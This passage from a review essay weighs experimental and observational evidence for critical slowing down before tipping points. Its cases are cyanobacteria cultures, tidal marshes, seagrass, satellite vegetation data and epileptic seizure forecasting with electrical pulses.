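| 1,000 | 20.6 | 45 | 0.06 | 17 | 20% |
| 1,047 | 18.9 | 62 | 0 | Infinite | Any loss |

Between 400 and 1,000 units, the density changes by only about 6% and is slightly higher at 1,000. Someone who watched only average density would think the culture was doing well. Over the same range, the recovery time more than triples and the loss the culture can withstand falls from 94% to 20%. Here the recovery rate correctly ranks the cultures by how much loss they can withstand, as Veraart and colleagues propose.

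The tipping point comes when the far wall receives 62 units. Cells there then produce exactly as much as they lose, so an extra cell at the dark end neither dies out nor multiplies. A small surplus or shortage therefore no longer decays exponentially, and a surplus shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to time. *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2020) describes the slowing in the living culture as "power-law-like". In theory, recovery follows a power law only at the tipping point, and at any safe distance from it the last part of a recovery is exponential.

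If the living culture had recovered as slowly as the model, about 42% of the displacement would have remained at 400 units of light when the next dilution came four and a half days later, and 77% at 1,000 units. This would have made the recovery rate harder to measure, because estimating a rate from a partial return requires a good estimate of the resting density, which was changing as the light rose.

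Autocorrelation would have been even harder to use. The reanalysis by Laitinen and colleagues used readings 75 minutes apart. At that interval, the rates in the table imply that autocorrelation rises from 0.990 at 400 units to 0.997 at 1,000, and a little instrument noise could hide a change that small. The measured autocorrelation would have risen a lot only if there were faster processes than the model contains, or if the real fluctuations grew relative to the noise.

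### Slow recovery in dim light

The culture at 100 units recovers from a small disturbance less than half as fast as the one at 400, but it is in no danger of sudden collapse because it has no alternative stable state. Even an almost empty vessel would fill again, since unshaded cells under that lamp multiply about 7% per day faster than they disappear. Van der Bolt and van Nes note that such a return takes very long compared with the system's usual timescale.

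Recovery is slow here because light is scarce. Removing cells lets more light reach the rest, but this speeds up their growth only slightly. Below about 62 units of light, even an unshaded cell can't grow fast enough to offset the losses, so the population disappears. Its density falls smoothly to zero as the light is lowered to this threshold, and the population can grow back as soon as the light rises above it again. The threshold is a transcritical bifurcation, the other type of threshold at which recovery slows.

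Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, class such thresholds as non-catastrophic and give an example from a living population. In an experiment, Drake and Griffen gave water fleas less and less food until the population could no longer sustain itself, and variation and autocorrelation both rose before it died out. Losing the population still matters, but an observer would probably notice the decline without any special indicator.

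With only one recovery test, an experimenter can't tell the two situations apart. In the model, the recovery rate is 0.08 per day both at 100 units and at about 950, where the culture is roughly 90% of the way to collapse. A second test under slightly brighter light would distinguish them, because recovery would speed up in the dim culture and slow down in the bright one.

In this model, recovery is fastest, at about 0.19 per day, when the light is at 365 units. The collapsed state first becomes stable at the same light level, so recovery begins to slow with increasing light just as a sudden collapse becomes possible. This coincidence follows from the way these cells share light, and there is no reason to expect it in other systems. Veraart and colleagues could interpret their slow recoveries because they repeated the test as the light rose and knew which threshold they were approaching.

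### Cells that adapt to the light

The model gives every cell the same fixed response to light, but living cells can change their response. Earlier work had demonstrated hysteresis unambiguously only within cells or their metabolism. In *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, Faassen, Veraart and colleagues looked for it in a whole population and found it, but the cells also adapted physiologically to the strong light, which prevented the extinction that theory predicted.

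In the model, a modest adaptation could raise the tipping point and speed up recovery. Suppose the cells adjust so that their whole production curve stretches by 20% towards brighter light, moving its peak from 150 to 180 units. Every light level in the table then rises by 20%, and the tipping point moves from 1,047 to about 1,260 units. Under 1,000 units, an adapted culture would recover at 0.12 per day, the same rate as an unadapted culture under 833 units, while an unadapted culture under 1,000 units would recover at 0.06 per day.

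The recovery test would correctly show that this culture is further from collapse than before. The error comes from combining tests made at different times. If the cells adapt while the light rises, each test measures a slightly different kind of cell, and a curve through the results describes none of them. Extending that curve to zero could put the tipping point far from its true position. If the cells then could adapt no further, recovery would start to slow more sharply than the earlier tests suggested.

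Adaptation can also distort a single recovery. Removing 10% of the model culture at 800 units raises the light at the far wall by almost 40% and the average light in the vessel by about 9%. *Rapid Adaptation of Cyanobacteria to Environmental Perturbations Is Achieved Through Structural Remodeling* describes the same problem in industrial cultivation, where moving a culture to a larger vessel dilutes it and abruptly changes the cells' exposure to light. If cells adjust to the brighter conditions within a few days, the experimenter sees both regrowth and adjustment. If the cells also make less pigment as they adjust, density estimates based on absorbed light will be too low, and recovery will look slower than it is.

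Adaptation doesn't necessarily remove the tipping point. *Optimal proteome allocation strategies for phototrophic growth in a light-limited chemostat* examines a model with two possible stable outcomes in which the cells redistribute their proteins to grow as fast as possible in the average light. When cells can't adapt, density is the only quantity that must recover, so diluting the culture always disturbs the right one. Adaptation adds a second quantity, the state of the photosynthetic machinery, which dilution may disturb only weakly even when it recovers more slowly than density.

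Faassen and colleagues also warn that slow change can hide the true state of a population. In the model, no dense culture can persist at 1,100 units, about 5% beyond the tipping point, yet one with 19 grams of cells per cubic metre would at first lose only about 0.3% of them per day. The collapse would take months, so an observer who visited for a week would probably record a stable population.

### When harmless tests add up

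Repeated testing carries a risk that calculations for a single perturbation don't capture: the culture may not recover fully before the next perturbation. At 1,000 units, removing 10% of the model culture takes it about halfway to the threshold. It would recover if left alone, but slowly, so if 10% is removed every four and a half days, each dilution starts from a lower density than the last. The second leaves the culture barely above the threshold, and the third pushes it below. At 400 units, the same schedule would do no lasting harm.

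The dilutions may have hastened the collapse in the real experiment, depending on how fast the living cells recovered, which can't be determined from the model. An experimenter can test this by keeping an undiluted culture under the same rising light and seeing whether it lasts longer. Waiting longer between dilutions as recovery slows also reduces the risk, but it leaves fewer tests just when the culture's condition is changing fastest, and it gives the light more time to change during each recovery.

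Adaptation complicates the choice further, because each dilution exposes the remaining cells to stronger light for a while, which may prepare them for the next increase. Frequent tests could weaken a population by removing cells but also strengthen it by accustoming the survivors to bright light. Comparison with an undiluted culture would show only the net effect, so the experimenter would also have to measure the cells' response to light from time to time.

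### One species in a vessel

The experiment works well because the system is simple. One species grows in one vessel, one outside condition changes, and the experimenters understand the feedback that leads to collapse. In a lake, a more light-tolerant species might take over as the first declined, and the total amount of algae could stay much the same while the mix of species changed. Wind, grazing animals and nutrients would also change during the test.

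The result also holds in budding yeast. *Network resilience* describes experiments by Dai and colleagues with this yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside its cells and shares the resulting sugars, so a population that is too sparse starves. The experimenters diluted the cultures daily, with heavier dilution bringing the populations closer to collapse. Across more than 46 replicate populations, the fluctuations grew larger and more autocorrelated as collapse approached.

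In the yeast experiment, the researchers also gave populations a one-day salt shock, a test that would be hard to justify outside a laboratory. Populations under light dilution recovered, and those under heavy dilution went extinct. Because the researchers had many replicates, they could destroy some populations to measure resilience directly instead of inferring it from the recovery rate.

Autocorrelation rose in both experiments, but variance rose only in the yeast. Replication may partly explain the difference, since fluctuations across dozens of populations give a steadier estimate than a single series does. The sources of noise also differed.

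Boettiger and colleagues count the yeast and cyanobacteria experiments among the best demonstrations that folds occur in living systems and that reliable warning can accompany them, provided researchers have enough data, replicates and controls. Researchers using a chemostat can get all of these within weeks, but the manager of a single lake has no replicate and usually no second lake similar enough to serve as a control.

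## Field experiments and natural disturbances

Field ecologists can rarely raise the stress on an ecosystem step by step, as Veraart and colleagues did with their lamp, so they usually look for a place where stress already varies over a short distance and compare how fast different spots recover. Tidal shores suit this approach because the sea covers low ground for longer each day than high ground.

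### Clipped plants in three marshes

Marsh plants slow the tide and trap mud, which raises the ground and shortens the time they spend under water. Where they die off, the ground may stay too low for new plants to establish, so marsh and bare flat can be alternative stable states. In *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2017) tested at two Dutch marshes, Hellegat and Paulina, whether recovery slows as flooding increases. They dug up 25-centimetre-square tussocks of cordgrass, with roots and soil, and replanted them at six heights spanning the limit of the plants' survival. At each height they clipped five tussocks to the ground and left five as controls.

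At the end of the growing season they harvested all the tussocks and calculated the recovery rate as

λ = −ln(1 − f)/Δt

where f is the regrown biomass as a fraction of the controls' biomass and Δt is the time since clipping. A tussock that reached half the weight of its controls in 104 days, the length of the Hellegat experiment, would have a recovery rate of 0.0067 per day and a recovery time of 150 days. A single harvest can't show whether the regrowth followed the exponential curve that this formula assumes.

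In a parallel experiment in a Maryland marsh, the team planted bulrushes in plastic pipes at nine heights. They clipped the plants in one rack of 54 pipes and left a second rack untouched. Recovery slowed with flooding in all three marshes. The American plants survived much longer flooding, probably because the small local tides rarely cover them completely.

Flooding time accounted for 18% of the variation in recovery rate at Hellegat, 28% at Paulina and 66% in Maryland. The reported p-values are consistent with regressions on 30 separate plots at each Dutch site and on nine row averages in Maryland. Averaging removes much of the scatter between individual plants, so the Maryland result may look stronger than it is.

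A plant in a pipe can't raise the ground beneath it, and an isolated tussock probably raises it little in one summer, so the clipping experiments mainly show how flooding weakens individual plants. Whether a whole marsh collapses also depends on the feedback between plants and mud.

### Twenty-five years of photographs

That feedback was present in the second part of the study, which used about 25 years of aerial photographs of the Dutch sites. Van Belzen and colleagues divided the photographs into cells 25 centimetres wide. If a cell had plants in one photograph and none in the next, they counted it as disturbed and recorded how long the plants took to return.

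Some cells were still bare when the series ended, and leaving them out would make recovery look too fast. The standard correction is to divide the number of recoveries by the total time all the cells spent bare. Suppose eight of ten cells recover after four years each and the other two are still bare after ten years. The recovery rate is 8/52, or 0.15 per year, while the eight recovered cells alone would give 0.25.

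The rates fell steadily along the gradient. The marsh gave way to bare flat where the sea covered the ground 47% of the time at Hellegat and 43% at Paulina. At intermediate flooding, the photographs showed mostly dense vegetation or bare ground and little in between, which is what alternative stable states would produce.

Theory predicts that most of the slowing before a fold comes late, so a steady decline looks more like the approach to a transcritical bifurcation. But the comparison is loose, because the rate measured from photographs is the yearly chance that a bare cell fills with plants again, not the rate at which a small displacement shrinks. Flooding time may also not correspond simply to the external condition in the equations.

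Van Belzen and colleagues then used the same images to calculate the variance among cells with similar flooding and the correlation between neighbouring cells. The table gives the share of variation that flooding time explained at each site.

| Measure | Hellegat | Paulina |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in the photographs | 83% | 59% |
| Regrowth after clipping | 18% | 28% |
| Variance among cells | 51% | 0% (not significant) |
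| Correlation between neighbouring cells | 59% | 20% (not significant) |

Both spatial statistics barely changed until flooding time reached 32%, then rose steeply. Van Belzen and colleagues conclude from this that measuring recovery directly is better. The photographic results support that conclusion, since recovery tracked flooding better than either statistic at both sites. The low figures for clipping come from single plots, while every other figure in the table comes from averages over many cells, so the comparison is not fair.

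The steep rise near the marsh edge may have another cause, because variance is naturally high where vegetated and bare cells lie side by side, however fast either recovers. More importantly, these statistics describe differences between places, so the study didn't test whether fluctuations over time would have revealed the slowing. Its strongest evidence for measuring recovery also came from unplanned erosion. An observer can time a recovery without causing the disturbance, if enough disturbances happen and are recorded.

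An experiment on rocky shores measured both recovery and fluctuations over time in biofilm, a thin layer of microscopic algae on the rock. Researchers exposed the biofilm to a range of temperatures that could push it into another state. It took longer to recover from small perturbations at higher temperatures, but the indicators based on fluctuations did not show this slowing. In related experiments, variance over time gave some warning when grazing was the stress, and spatial indicators rose markedly as researchers thinned a canopy of large seaweeds. Fluctuations were therefore informative in some shore communities, but recovery was the more reliable measure in the biofilm experiment.

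### Does slow regrowth mean that a tipping point is near?

At Banc d'Arguin, on the coast of Mauritania, seagrass grows on tidal flats beside the Sahara, and the highest meadows dry out most. El-Hacen, Bouma and colleagues (2018) tested recovery there in *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass*. They killed all the seagrass in plots at two heights on the shore by covering them with plastic tarpaulins for about two weeks. At each height, they cleared 27 plots of 1 square metre and three of 9 square metres.

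Seagrass grew back from the edges by extending its underground stems, mainly in winter and spring. The table shows how far the edges advanced per day in those seasons.

| Plot size | Low on the shore | High on the shore | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square metre | 0.51 mm | 0.10 mm | 5.1 |
| 9 square metres | 0.23 mm | 0.03 mm | 7.7 |

The average of the two ratios gives the study's main result, that recovery was 6.4 times slower on the higher ground. The figure for large, high plots is uncertain because its stated standard error of 0.1 is more than three times the estimate. But the contrast between the heights was still clear, since the low plots recovered almost completely within two years and none of the high ones did. The large, high plots had still not fully recovered after three and a half years. Heavy sediment deposits also set the seagrass back during the experiment, especially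 on the higher ground.

El-Hacen and colleagues conclude that the high meadows are closer to a tipping point. A simpler explanation for the meadows' slow recovery is that seagrass grows slowly where it dries out. The model cyanobacteria recovered slowly in dim light for a similar reason, though they were in no danger of sudden collapse.

There is some evidence for a tipping point. Earlier mass die-offs mainly struck high meadows, and the effect of plot size suggests a feedback. If the edges' speed of advance depended only on growing conditions, it would be the same in large and small plots. But the edges advanced faster in small plots than in large ones, about twice as fast on low ground and three times as fast on high ground, so a larger bare area may make its surroundings harder to recolonise. The sediment surface had also sunk further in the large plots after six months. However, plants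 enter a corner from two sides, and corners make up more of a small plot, which could explain part of the difference in speed.

El-Hacen and colleagues propose that microbial films on bare sediment keep the seagrass out, and their statistical model linked denser films to slower regrowth. But the films were generally thinner in the cleared plots than in the intact meadow, which is hard to reconcile with films taking over bare ground. Seagrass regrew at least gradually in all the plots, and two heights are too few to show whether the recovery rate is approaching zero. The experiment shows that the high meadows would take years to recover from damage, but it doesn't establish that they are close to a sudden shift.

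Clearing plots of many sizes at several heights would be a better test. If slow growth is the only problem, even large clearings should eventually close. If a tipping point is near, clearings above a certain size should stay bare or spread, and that size should shrink with height.

### Places along a gradient as a substitute for time

Both shore studies use differences between places to predict what would happen at one place as conditions worsened. This works only if the places are alike in everything else that affects recovery. In the Dutch marshes, cordgrass dominates the low ground and other plants replace it higher up, so the photographs compare the recovery of different species as well as different flooding times. The transplant experiment avoids this problem by moving the same species, with its soil, to every height, which makes its weaker correlations more valuable than they look.

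Differences in vegetation are an even bigger problem on a global scale. *Water memory effects and their impacts on global vegetation productivity and resilience* uses satellite data to show that vegetation recovers more slowly where less rain falls, but cautions that differences in tree cover and canopy height could be the cause. Savanna may recover more slowly than rainforest because its plants are different, even if neither is close to a shift.

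Adaptation can bias the comparison in the other direction. Plant populations that have lived under stress for generations may recover faster than newly stressed ones would, and the gradient would then understate the effect of a sudden change. A gradient can help managers decide which places need attention first, but to learn whether one place is losing resilience, they would have to repeat the test there over the years.

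### Repeated pulses in lake water

In *Phytoplankton responses to repeated pulse perturbations*, Stelzer, Mesman and colleagues (2022) raised the stress over time. They filled eighteen 10-litre containers with water from a Dutch lake and added phosphate to twelve of them in three steps. Six were meant to reach roughly 35 times the original phosphorus concentration, and the other six about 70 times.

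On days 4, 40 and 68, the researchers took 15% to 50% of the water from every container, treated it overnight with hydrogen peroxide to kill organisms, and poured it back. The dead cells released nutrients, so algae bloomed each time, and a container counted as recovered when the bloom ended.

Chlorophyll, a measure of the amount of algae, rose almost twice as far in the enriched containers as in the others. But the rise relative to the level before each pulse didn't differ significantly, and neither did the recovery. Recovery became less complete with successive pulses in all three groups, and some containers didn't recover at all after the third pulse.

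This result is only weak evidence against critical slowing down. Nobody had shown that the added phosphate was bringing these communities towards a tipping point. In the first bloom, chlorophyll reached 40 to 60 times its starting level, far beyond the small displacements the theory applies to. Stelzer and colleagues also measured how completely chlorophyll returned rather than how fast.

They attribute the loss of recovery to the repeated pulses. But every container received the pulses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pulses from the effect of 105 days in a closed vessel that no new organisms could reach. After the first pulse, chlorophyll returned towards its earlier level while the total volume of microbes stayed high, so measuring only chlorophyll would have missed a lasting change in the community.

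### Clearing a small patch

The seagrass team killed 108 square metres of vegetation in a region with 500 square kilometres of tidal flats. Disturbing a whole ecosystem would cost far more, and the rules that protect many habitats would forbid it. Researchers can more practically clear a small patch, as van de Leemput and colleagues did in their simulation of a harvested landscape.

Recovery from a clearing is not critical slowing down in the strict sense, because clearing has already pushed the patch into the other state. The patch recovers only if plants move in from outside, so heavy harvesting slows recovery by weakening the surrounding vegetation.

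The theory of spreading fronts explains when this process fails. For a round clearing of radius R, much wider than the transition zone at its edge, the radius changes at approximately

dR/dt = −v − D/R

Here v is the speed at which a straight edge of vegetation advances, and D is the rate at which plants disperse. The term D/R reflects the advantage of a small gap, which has vegetation on all sides. As harvesting increases, v falls to zero at a level called the Maxwell point and then becomes negative, so a straight edge retreats. Beyond this point, clearings with a radius smaller than D/|v| still close, but larger ones expand and can destroy the vegetation across the whole landscape.

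Solving the model's equations gives a Maxwell point at a harvest rate of about 2.35. The vegetated and overharvested states coexist between rates of about 1.79 and 2.60, so a sufficiently large clearing could trigger a collapse at rates between about 2.35 and 2.60, nearly a third of that range. The critical radius grows with the square root of the dispersal coefficient, D, so a clearing of a given size is more likely to trigger a collapse where plants disperse poorly. This agrees with the simulations, in which even small clearings triggered collapse when dispersal was low.

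In a landscape of separate patches, such as a group of ponds, a cleared patch may also stay bare without affecting the rest. Such a patch has no recovery time to measure, but failures to recover became more common in the simulations as collapse approached, so an increase in them is also a warning sign.

Recovery measurements vary more in uneven landscapes. When van de Leemput and colleagues varied growing conditions and placed the clearings at random, recovery still slowed on average as collapse approached, but individual results differed widely. Correcting for the size of each clearing, or for the number of patches connected to it, removed some of the variation. Without this information, an experimenter comparing a few clearings could easily mistake a poorly connected site for a fragile ecosystem.

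Organisms may also respond in ways that the model leaves out. Clearings in seagrass can attract swans, which delay or prevent regrowth. Some plants, including the clipped marsh plants, can regrow from underground parts, so their recovery depends much less on their surroundings. In lakes where water mixes quickly, the effect of a local disturbance soon spreads out, so tracking the whole population works better.

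Even when the method works, it measures how well the landscape recovers from a clearing of one particular size, not how close it is to the ordinary tipping point. This is useful to a manager who expects disturbances of about that size, but it may underestimate the danger from larger ones.

### Fires and droughts seen by satellite

Fires, droughts and storms damage vegetation over far larger areas than any experimenter could, and satellites record both the loss and the regrowth. A global study in 2022 compared the recovery measured after such events with the recovery implied by natural fluctuations. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data* (2023) treats the study as confirmation that variance and autocorrelation can measure the resilience of vegetation.

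The researchers searched records from 1992 to 2017 for abrupt falls in vegetation optical depth, a microwave measurement that reflects how much water plants hold above ground. They fitted an exponential curve to the five years after each fall and obtained usable recovery rates for 11,538 events. They then compared these rates with the autocorrelation and variance during the five years before each event.

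Vegetation that recovered faster had lower autocorrelation and variance, roughly as the formulas predict. The agreement improved when the researchers kept only the recoveries that followed an exponential curve closely, so errors in the measured rates probably caused part of the mismatch. Rates inferred from autocorrelation were mostly too low, and those inferred from variance were mostly too high.

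The review *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* describes the relationship as confirmed with both microwave satellite data and satellite measurements of greenness, but the match was much weaker for greenness. A burnt forest can turn green again within a few years because grass has replaced the trees, while its microwave optical depth stays low until the vegetation is dense again.

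The study included only places where vegetation returned to its earlier state, which excludes any ecosystem that a disturbance had shifted to another state. Because it compared different places, it supports using fluctuations to rank places by recovery rate, but it doesn't show that rising autocorrelation at one place means recovery there is slowing.

Large natural disturbances made it possible to check the passive method, but most places had only one during the record, too few to measure a change in recovery. The researchers therefore had to use fluctuations to study trends. Among the areas with a significant trend in at least one indicator, the share that appeared to be losing resilience rose from 28% in 1992–2004 to 59% in 2004–2017.

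### Later checks on the satellite method

The microwave record combined several satellites, whose different noise levels could create false trends. *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data* avoided this by analysing sensors separately, and still found a loss of resilience in the Amazon. As a check, it compared three indicators: spatial correlation, autocorrelation and variance.

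Smith and Boers (2023), in *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density*, used optical satellite data to compare recovery rates inferred from autocorrelation with those inferred from variance. The two should agree if the theory applies. They agreed fairly well in shrubland and many other sparsely vegetated areas, but often differed by more than a factor of two in tropical rainforest and the far north. Smith and Boers consider the estimates unreliable in such regions.

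This check is weaker than it seems, because the two estimates are not independent, as Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, showed. Let a be the autocorrelation between successive readings and V the variance. With time measured in steps between readings, the two estimates are

λ = −ln a and λ = −½ ln(1 − s²/V)

where s² is the variance of the noise. Analysts can't observe the noise, so they estimate s² from whatever remains after using each reading to predict the next. In a long record without gaps, this remainder is about V(1 − a²). Putting that into the second formula turns it into the first. The two rates will then agree even if the theory is wrong for the system.

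Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues simulated identical vegetation everywhere, then removed as many readings for each type of land cover as were missing from the satellite record. These gaps alone reproduced most of the pattern that Smith and Boers had found. Rainforest may stand out mainly because clouds often hide it, rather than because its trees recover unusually.

Song, Knighton and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological fidelity of a satellite-derived forest resilience indicator in the Amazon*, looked for evidence on the ground at nine forest plots by comparing autocorrelation with the trees' hydraulic safety margin, or how much further the trees could dry out before losing half their capacity to carry water. Forests with wider margins had lower autocorrelation, which suggests faster recovery. The margin explained up to 57% of the variation between plots, and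 adding the local water deficit raised this to up to 83%.

These percentages come from only nine plots and from the most successful settings. Song and colleagues tried 147 combinations of seven vegetation indices, three sampling intervals and seven window lengths. The clearest results came from three closely related indices with one reading every two months, while monthly readings gave weak and non-significant correlations. With so many combinations and so few plots, chance could have produced some of the strong correlations. The study also did not measure recovery itself. The safety margin measures how well trees withstand drought, which could plausibly explain differences in recovery.

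## Experiments that tried both methods on the same brains

An epileptic seizure is an abrupt shift from ordinary brain activity to intense, synchronised firing. Many researchers treat it as a tipping event, in which a brain moves from a normal state to a seizure state as its excitability (how readily its neurons excite one another) rises. Brains suit a comparison of the two methods better than marshes or forests do. Surgeons implant electrodes in some patients to find where their seizures start, and these electrodes record voltage continuously and can also deliver weak pulses. Most of the response to a pulse is over within about a second, so researchers can repeat the test thousands of times. Seizures also recur, so researchers can check a warning sign against many seizures in the same brain.

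### Seizures in passive recordings

Researchers disagree about whether recovery slows before a seizure. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) examined 105 seizures in 28 patients, using recordings from about 1,650 sites in the brain. At each site, they compared variance and autocorrelation in the four hours before seizures with the rest of the recording. They repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times to see how large a difference chance could produce.

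About one site in seven passed this test, and most of those pointed to faster recovery before seizures. Only two or three patients showed slowing, at 1–2% of their recording sites. Both statistics also followed a strong daily rhythm, which could have hidden a weaker signal.

Maturana, Meisel and colleagues (2020), in *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, analysed 2,871 seizures in 14 patients with long-term implants and reached the opposite conclusion. Autocorrelation and variance rose and fell over about a day, and in some patients also over cycles of 3 to 30 days. Seizures tended to occur while the two statistics were rising, although in four patients most occurred while they were falling.

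The length of the records may explain part of the disagreement. Wilkat and colleagues had about three days of recording per patient, which is too short to reveal a weekly cycle, while Maturana and colleagues had about 17 months. But a cycle is weaker evidence than slowing itself, because sleep or medication could change both the voltage statistics and the risk of a seizure.

A seizure may also begin without any loss of stability, if a random disturbance carries the brain over the threshold. Flynn, McCafferty and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying absence seizure generation mechanisms*, built a model that produces seizures through slow drift past a tipping point, noise alone, or both. They trained a classifier on the model's output and applied it to thousands of seizures in three rats with absence epilepsy, and it assigned the largest share to noise alone. This result depends on how closely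 the model resembles a rat's brain, and other types of seizure may start differently.

Even if noise causes many seizures, either method could still identify periods when the brain is close to the seizure threshold. Wilkat and colleagues write that the ideal test for slowing would be to measure the brain's response to small perturbations, but that this may not be feasible in general.

### Pulses in a simulated brain

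In *Active probing to highlight approaching transitions to ictal states*, Carvalho, Moraes and colleagues (2021) used a simulation to find out when pulses would help. They modelled two connected groups of neurons, representing the left and right hippocampus, a part of the brain where many human seizures start. Their neural mass model describes the average activity of each group rather than individual cells.

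In separate simulations, the researchers gradually moved the model towards seizures by strengthening excitation in one group, weakening its inhibition, or strengthening the connection between the two groups. During each simulation, they delivered a 10-millisecond pulse every two seconds and calculated variance, autocorrelation and other statistics from the 0.4 seconds after each pulse.

When excitation rose, the variance of the failing group clearly rose even without pulses. The other two changes had little or no visible effect on the passive signal, but the responses to pulses revealed them. But when Carvalho and colleagues stimulated only the healthy group, its responses did not reveal that inhibition was weakening in the other group.

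### Three levels of excitability

Lepeu, van Maren and colleagues (2024), in *The critical dynamics of hippocampal seizures*, compared the methods in living brains whose excitability they controlled with drugs. Their main experiments used 17 mice without epilepsy, in which they had modified neurons to fire in response to light (optogenetics). They also electrically stimulated the brains of ten epilepsy patients.

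Diazepam, a benzodiazepine, strengthens inhibition in the brain and so lowers excitability. Pentylenetetrazole (PTZ) blocks inhibition and raises excitability. In these sessions, the mice received PTZ doses meant to be too low to cause seizures. Saline injections served as the control.

Lepeu and colleagues measured resilience directly by giving the mice longer and longer trains of light pulses until a seizure began. As a gentler test, they used single 3-millisecond pulses at 12 intensities. The area under the input-output curve, which plots response size against pulse intensity, runs from 0 for a brain that responds to no pulse to 1 for a brain that responds fully to even the weakest. The table shows how each drug changed these measures and the passive statistics in mice, relative to the control.

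| Measure | Diazepam | PTZ |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation needed to cause a seizure | +97% | −17% |
| Area under the input-output curve | −17% | +15% |
| Autocorrelation | −10% | +14% |
| Correlation between electrodes | −8% | +12% |
| Variance | Not significant | +26% |
| Skewness (asymmetry of the fluctuations) | Not significant | +34% |

Both methods detected the drugs, and every passive statistic moved in the expected direction, though not always significantly. Mice that responded more strongly to single pulses were also less resilient, in that they needed less stimulation to have a seizure. This relationship accounted for only about 20% of the variation across 87 sessions, so the response to a single pulse was a rough guide to resilience.

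These tests used response size as a proxy for recovery rate. Lepeu and colleagues measured each response by its line length, the sum of the rises and falls in voltage over a quarter of a second. In the Epileptor, a model of seizures with a fold bifurcation, line length reflected how far the system travelled before returning to rest. They reason that a flatter valley should produce both longer excursions and slower returns.

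But line length does not measure speed. Suppose a pulse raises the voltage by h and the voltage then returns at the rate λ. Over a window of length T, the line length is

h + h(1 − e^(−λT))

A slower return makes this total smaller, because less of the fall happens within the window. The larger values under PTZ must therefore come from stronger or more jagged responses. These values fit a rise in excitability, but they don't directly measure critical slowing down.

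### One pulse or four seconds of recording

Averages over many pulses are of limited use to a device that must judge a brain's current state. Lepeu and colleagues therefore used data from the eight mice that had received both drugs to train classifiers to identify the drug condition from a single trial. With three equally common conditions, guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

The classifier identified the condition with a median accuracy of 83% from the 0.25 seconds after one pulse. A classifier that combined five passive statistics from four seconds of recording reached 76%, while individual passive statistics reached about 50%. The difference between 83% and 76% was just significant (p = 0.04). Adding the passive statistics to the pulse response did not noticeably improve accuracy.

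The two classifiers also received different kinds of data. The pulse classifier had the full voltage trace from 12 electrodes after each pulse, which could amount to 6,000 readings at the recording rate, while the passive classifier had only summary statistics. Training the passive classifier on the full trace might have narrowed or even closed the gap.

The mice received each drug on a different day, and the classifiers were trained and tested on trials from the same animal. If trials from one session were in both the training and the test data, a classifier could have learned to recognise the day, for example from a slight change in an electrode, as well as the level of excitability. This could have raised the accuracy of both methods.

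In seven patients, the response to pulses across connected brain areas fell by 23% after a benzodiazepine, while the correlation between electrodes in passive recordings did not change significantly. Lepeu and colleagues conclude that pulses can reveal changes in brain networks that passive recordings miss. But the variance and autocorrelation of passive recordings from the patients' hippocampus fell by 16% and 6%, so passive monitoring also detected the drug's effect.

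### The half hour before a seizure

Forecasting a spontaneous seizure is harder than recognising the effect of a drug. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attempted it in *Perturbation‐induced responses improved seizure forecasting in epileptic rats*, using data from an earlier experiment. Six rats had received tetanus toxin in the hippocampus, which caused an average of about 1,600 seizures each over two months. Three control rats had received an injection without the toxin.

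The experimenters delivered an electrical pulse every three seconds for five minutes, stopped for five minutes, and repeated this cycle for about 23 hours a day. Each rat received roughly 900,000 pulses in total. The breaks provided passive recordings from the same brain within minutes of the active ones.

Chang and colleagues described each response with 19 features, such as its initial size, its rate of decay and its power in different frequency bands. They compared the 30 minutes before a seizure with quiet periods more than an hour before the next seizure. Because the responses drifted as the disease developed, the team divided each rat's history into ten phases. They trained a model with the five best features on one phase and tested it on the next.

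They scored the model by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of pre-seizure periods correctly flagged against the share of quiet periods wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold is relaxed. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen pre-seizure period gets a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet one. Suppose two pre-seizure periods score 0.9 and 0.6, and three quiet periods score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The pre-seizure period has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

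Pulse responses gave an area of about 0.82 in the earliest test and above 0.9 in most phases. Chang and colleagues describe 0.95 as the highest value in one place and as a level that most results exceeded in another. The best passive features, taken from ten-second windows during the breaks, stayed close to 0.5. A model built from the control rats' pulse responses also scored about 0.5 when given the epileptic rats' seizure times, so time of day is unlikely to explain the result.

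To make the comparison fairer, Chang and colleagues repeated it with five measures of power and frequency that they could calculate with or without a pulse. The pulse responses still did better in every rat, though less well than they had with the best features.

Their results provide little information about the recovery rate itself. One of the 19 features, the exponential rate at which the first part of the response decayed, comes close to measuring λ, but it was not among the five best. The model relied on the initial size of the response and on its power and frequency content. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the responses did not show typical critical slowing down, perhaps because the seizures began in the hippocampus and the recordings came from a screw electrode outside it.

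They also chose the five best features by average performance over all phases, including the phases later used for testing. This may have made the forecasts look somewhat better than they would have been in real use. They chose the passive features in the same way, so this selection method probably doesn't explain the large gap between the methods.

The rats' seizures came in clusters, with a median gap of about 12 minutes. Chang and colleagues excluded pre-seizure periods shorter than half an hour, but some of the remaining periods may still have begun soon after an earlier seizure. The model could then have partly detected the after-effects of one seizure instead of the approach of the next.

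Even an area of 0.95 would not guarantee a useful alarm for a patient. Suppose a device flags 90% of the half hours before seizures and wrongly flags 10% of quiet periods, which corresponds to an area of about 0.96. Pre-seizure periods made up about a fifth of the time Chang and colleagues compared, so roughly 70% of alarms would be correct in their data. For someone with one seizure a week, only about 3% of alarms would be correct.

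### A day of pulses in eight patients

Laiou, Kraljevic and colleagues (2025), in *Seizure forecasting by tracking cortical response to electrical stimulation*, tried forecasting in people. Eight patients who already had electrodes in place before surgery received a pair of pulses every five minutes for 12 to 26 hours. The model used the variance and autocorrelation of the voltage, either after a pulse or in the second before a new pair began. Because it used the same statistics in both cases, this comparison isolates the effect of the pulse better than the classifiers in mice did.

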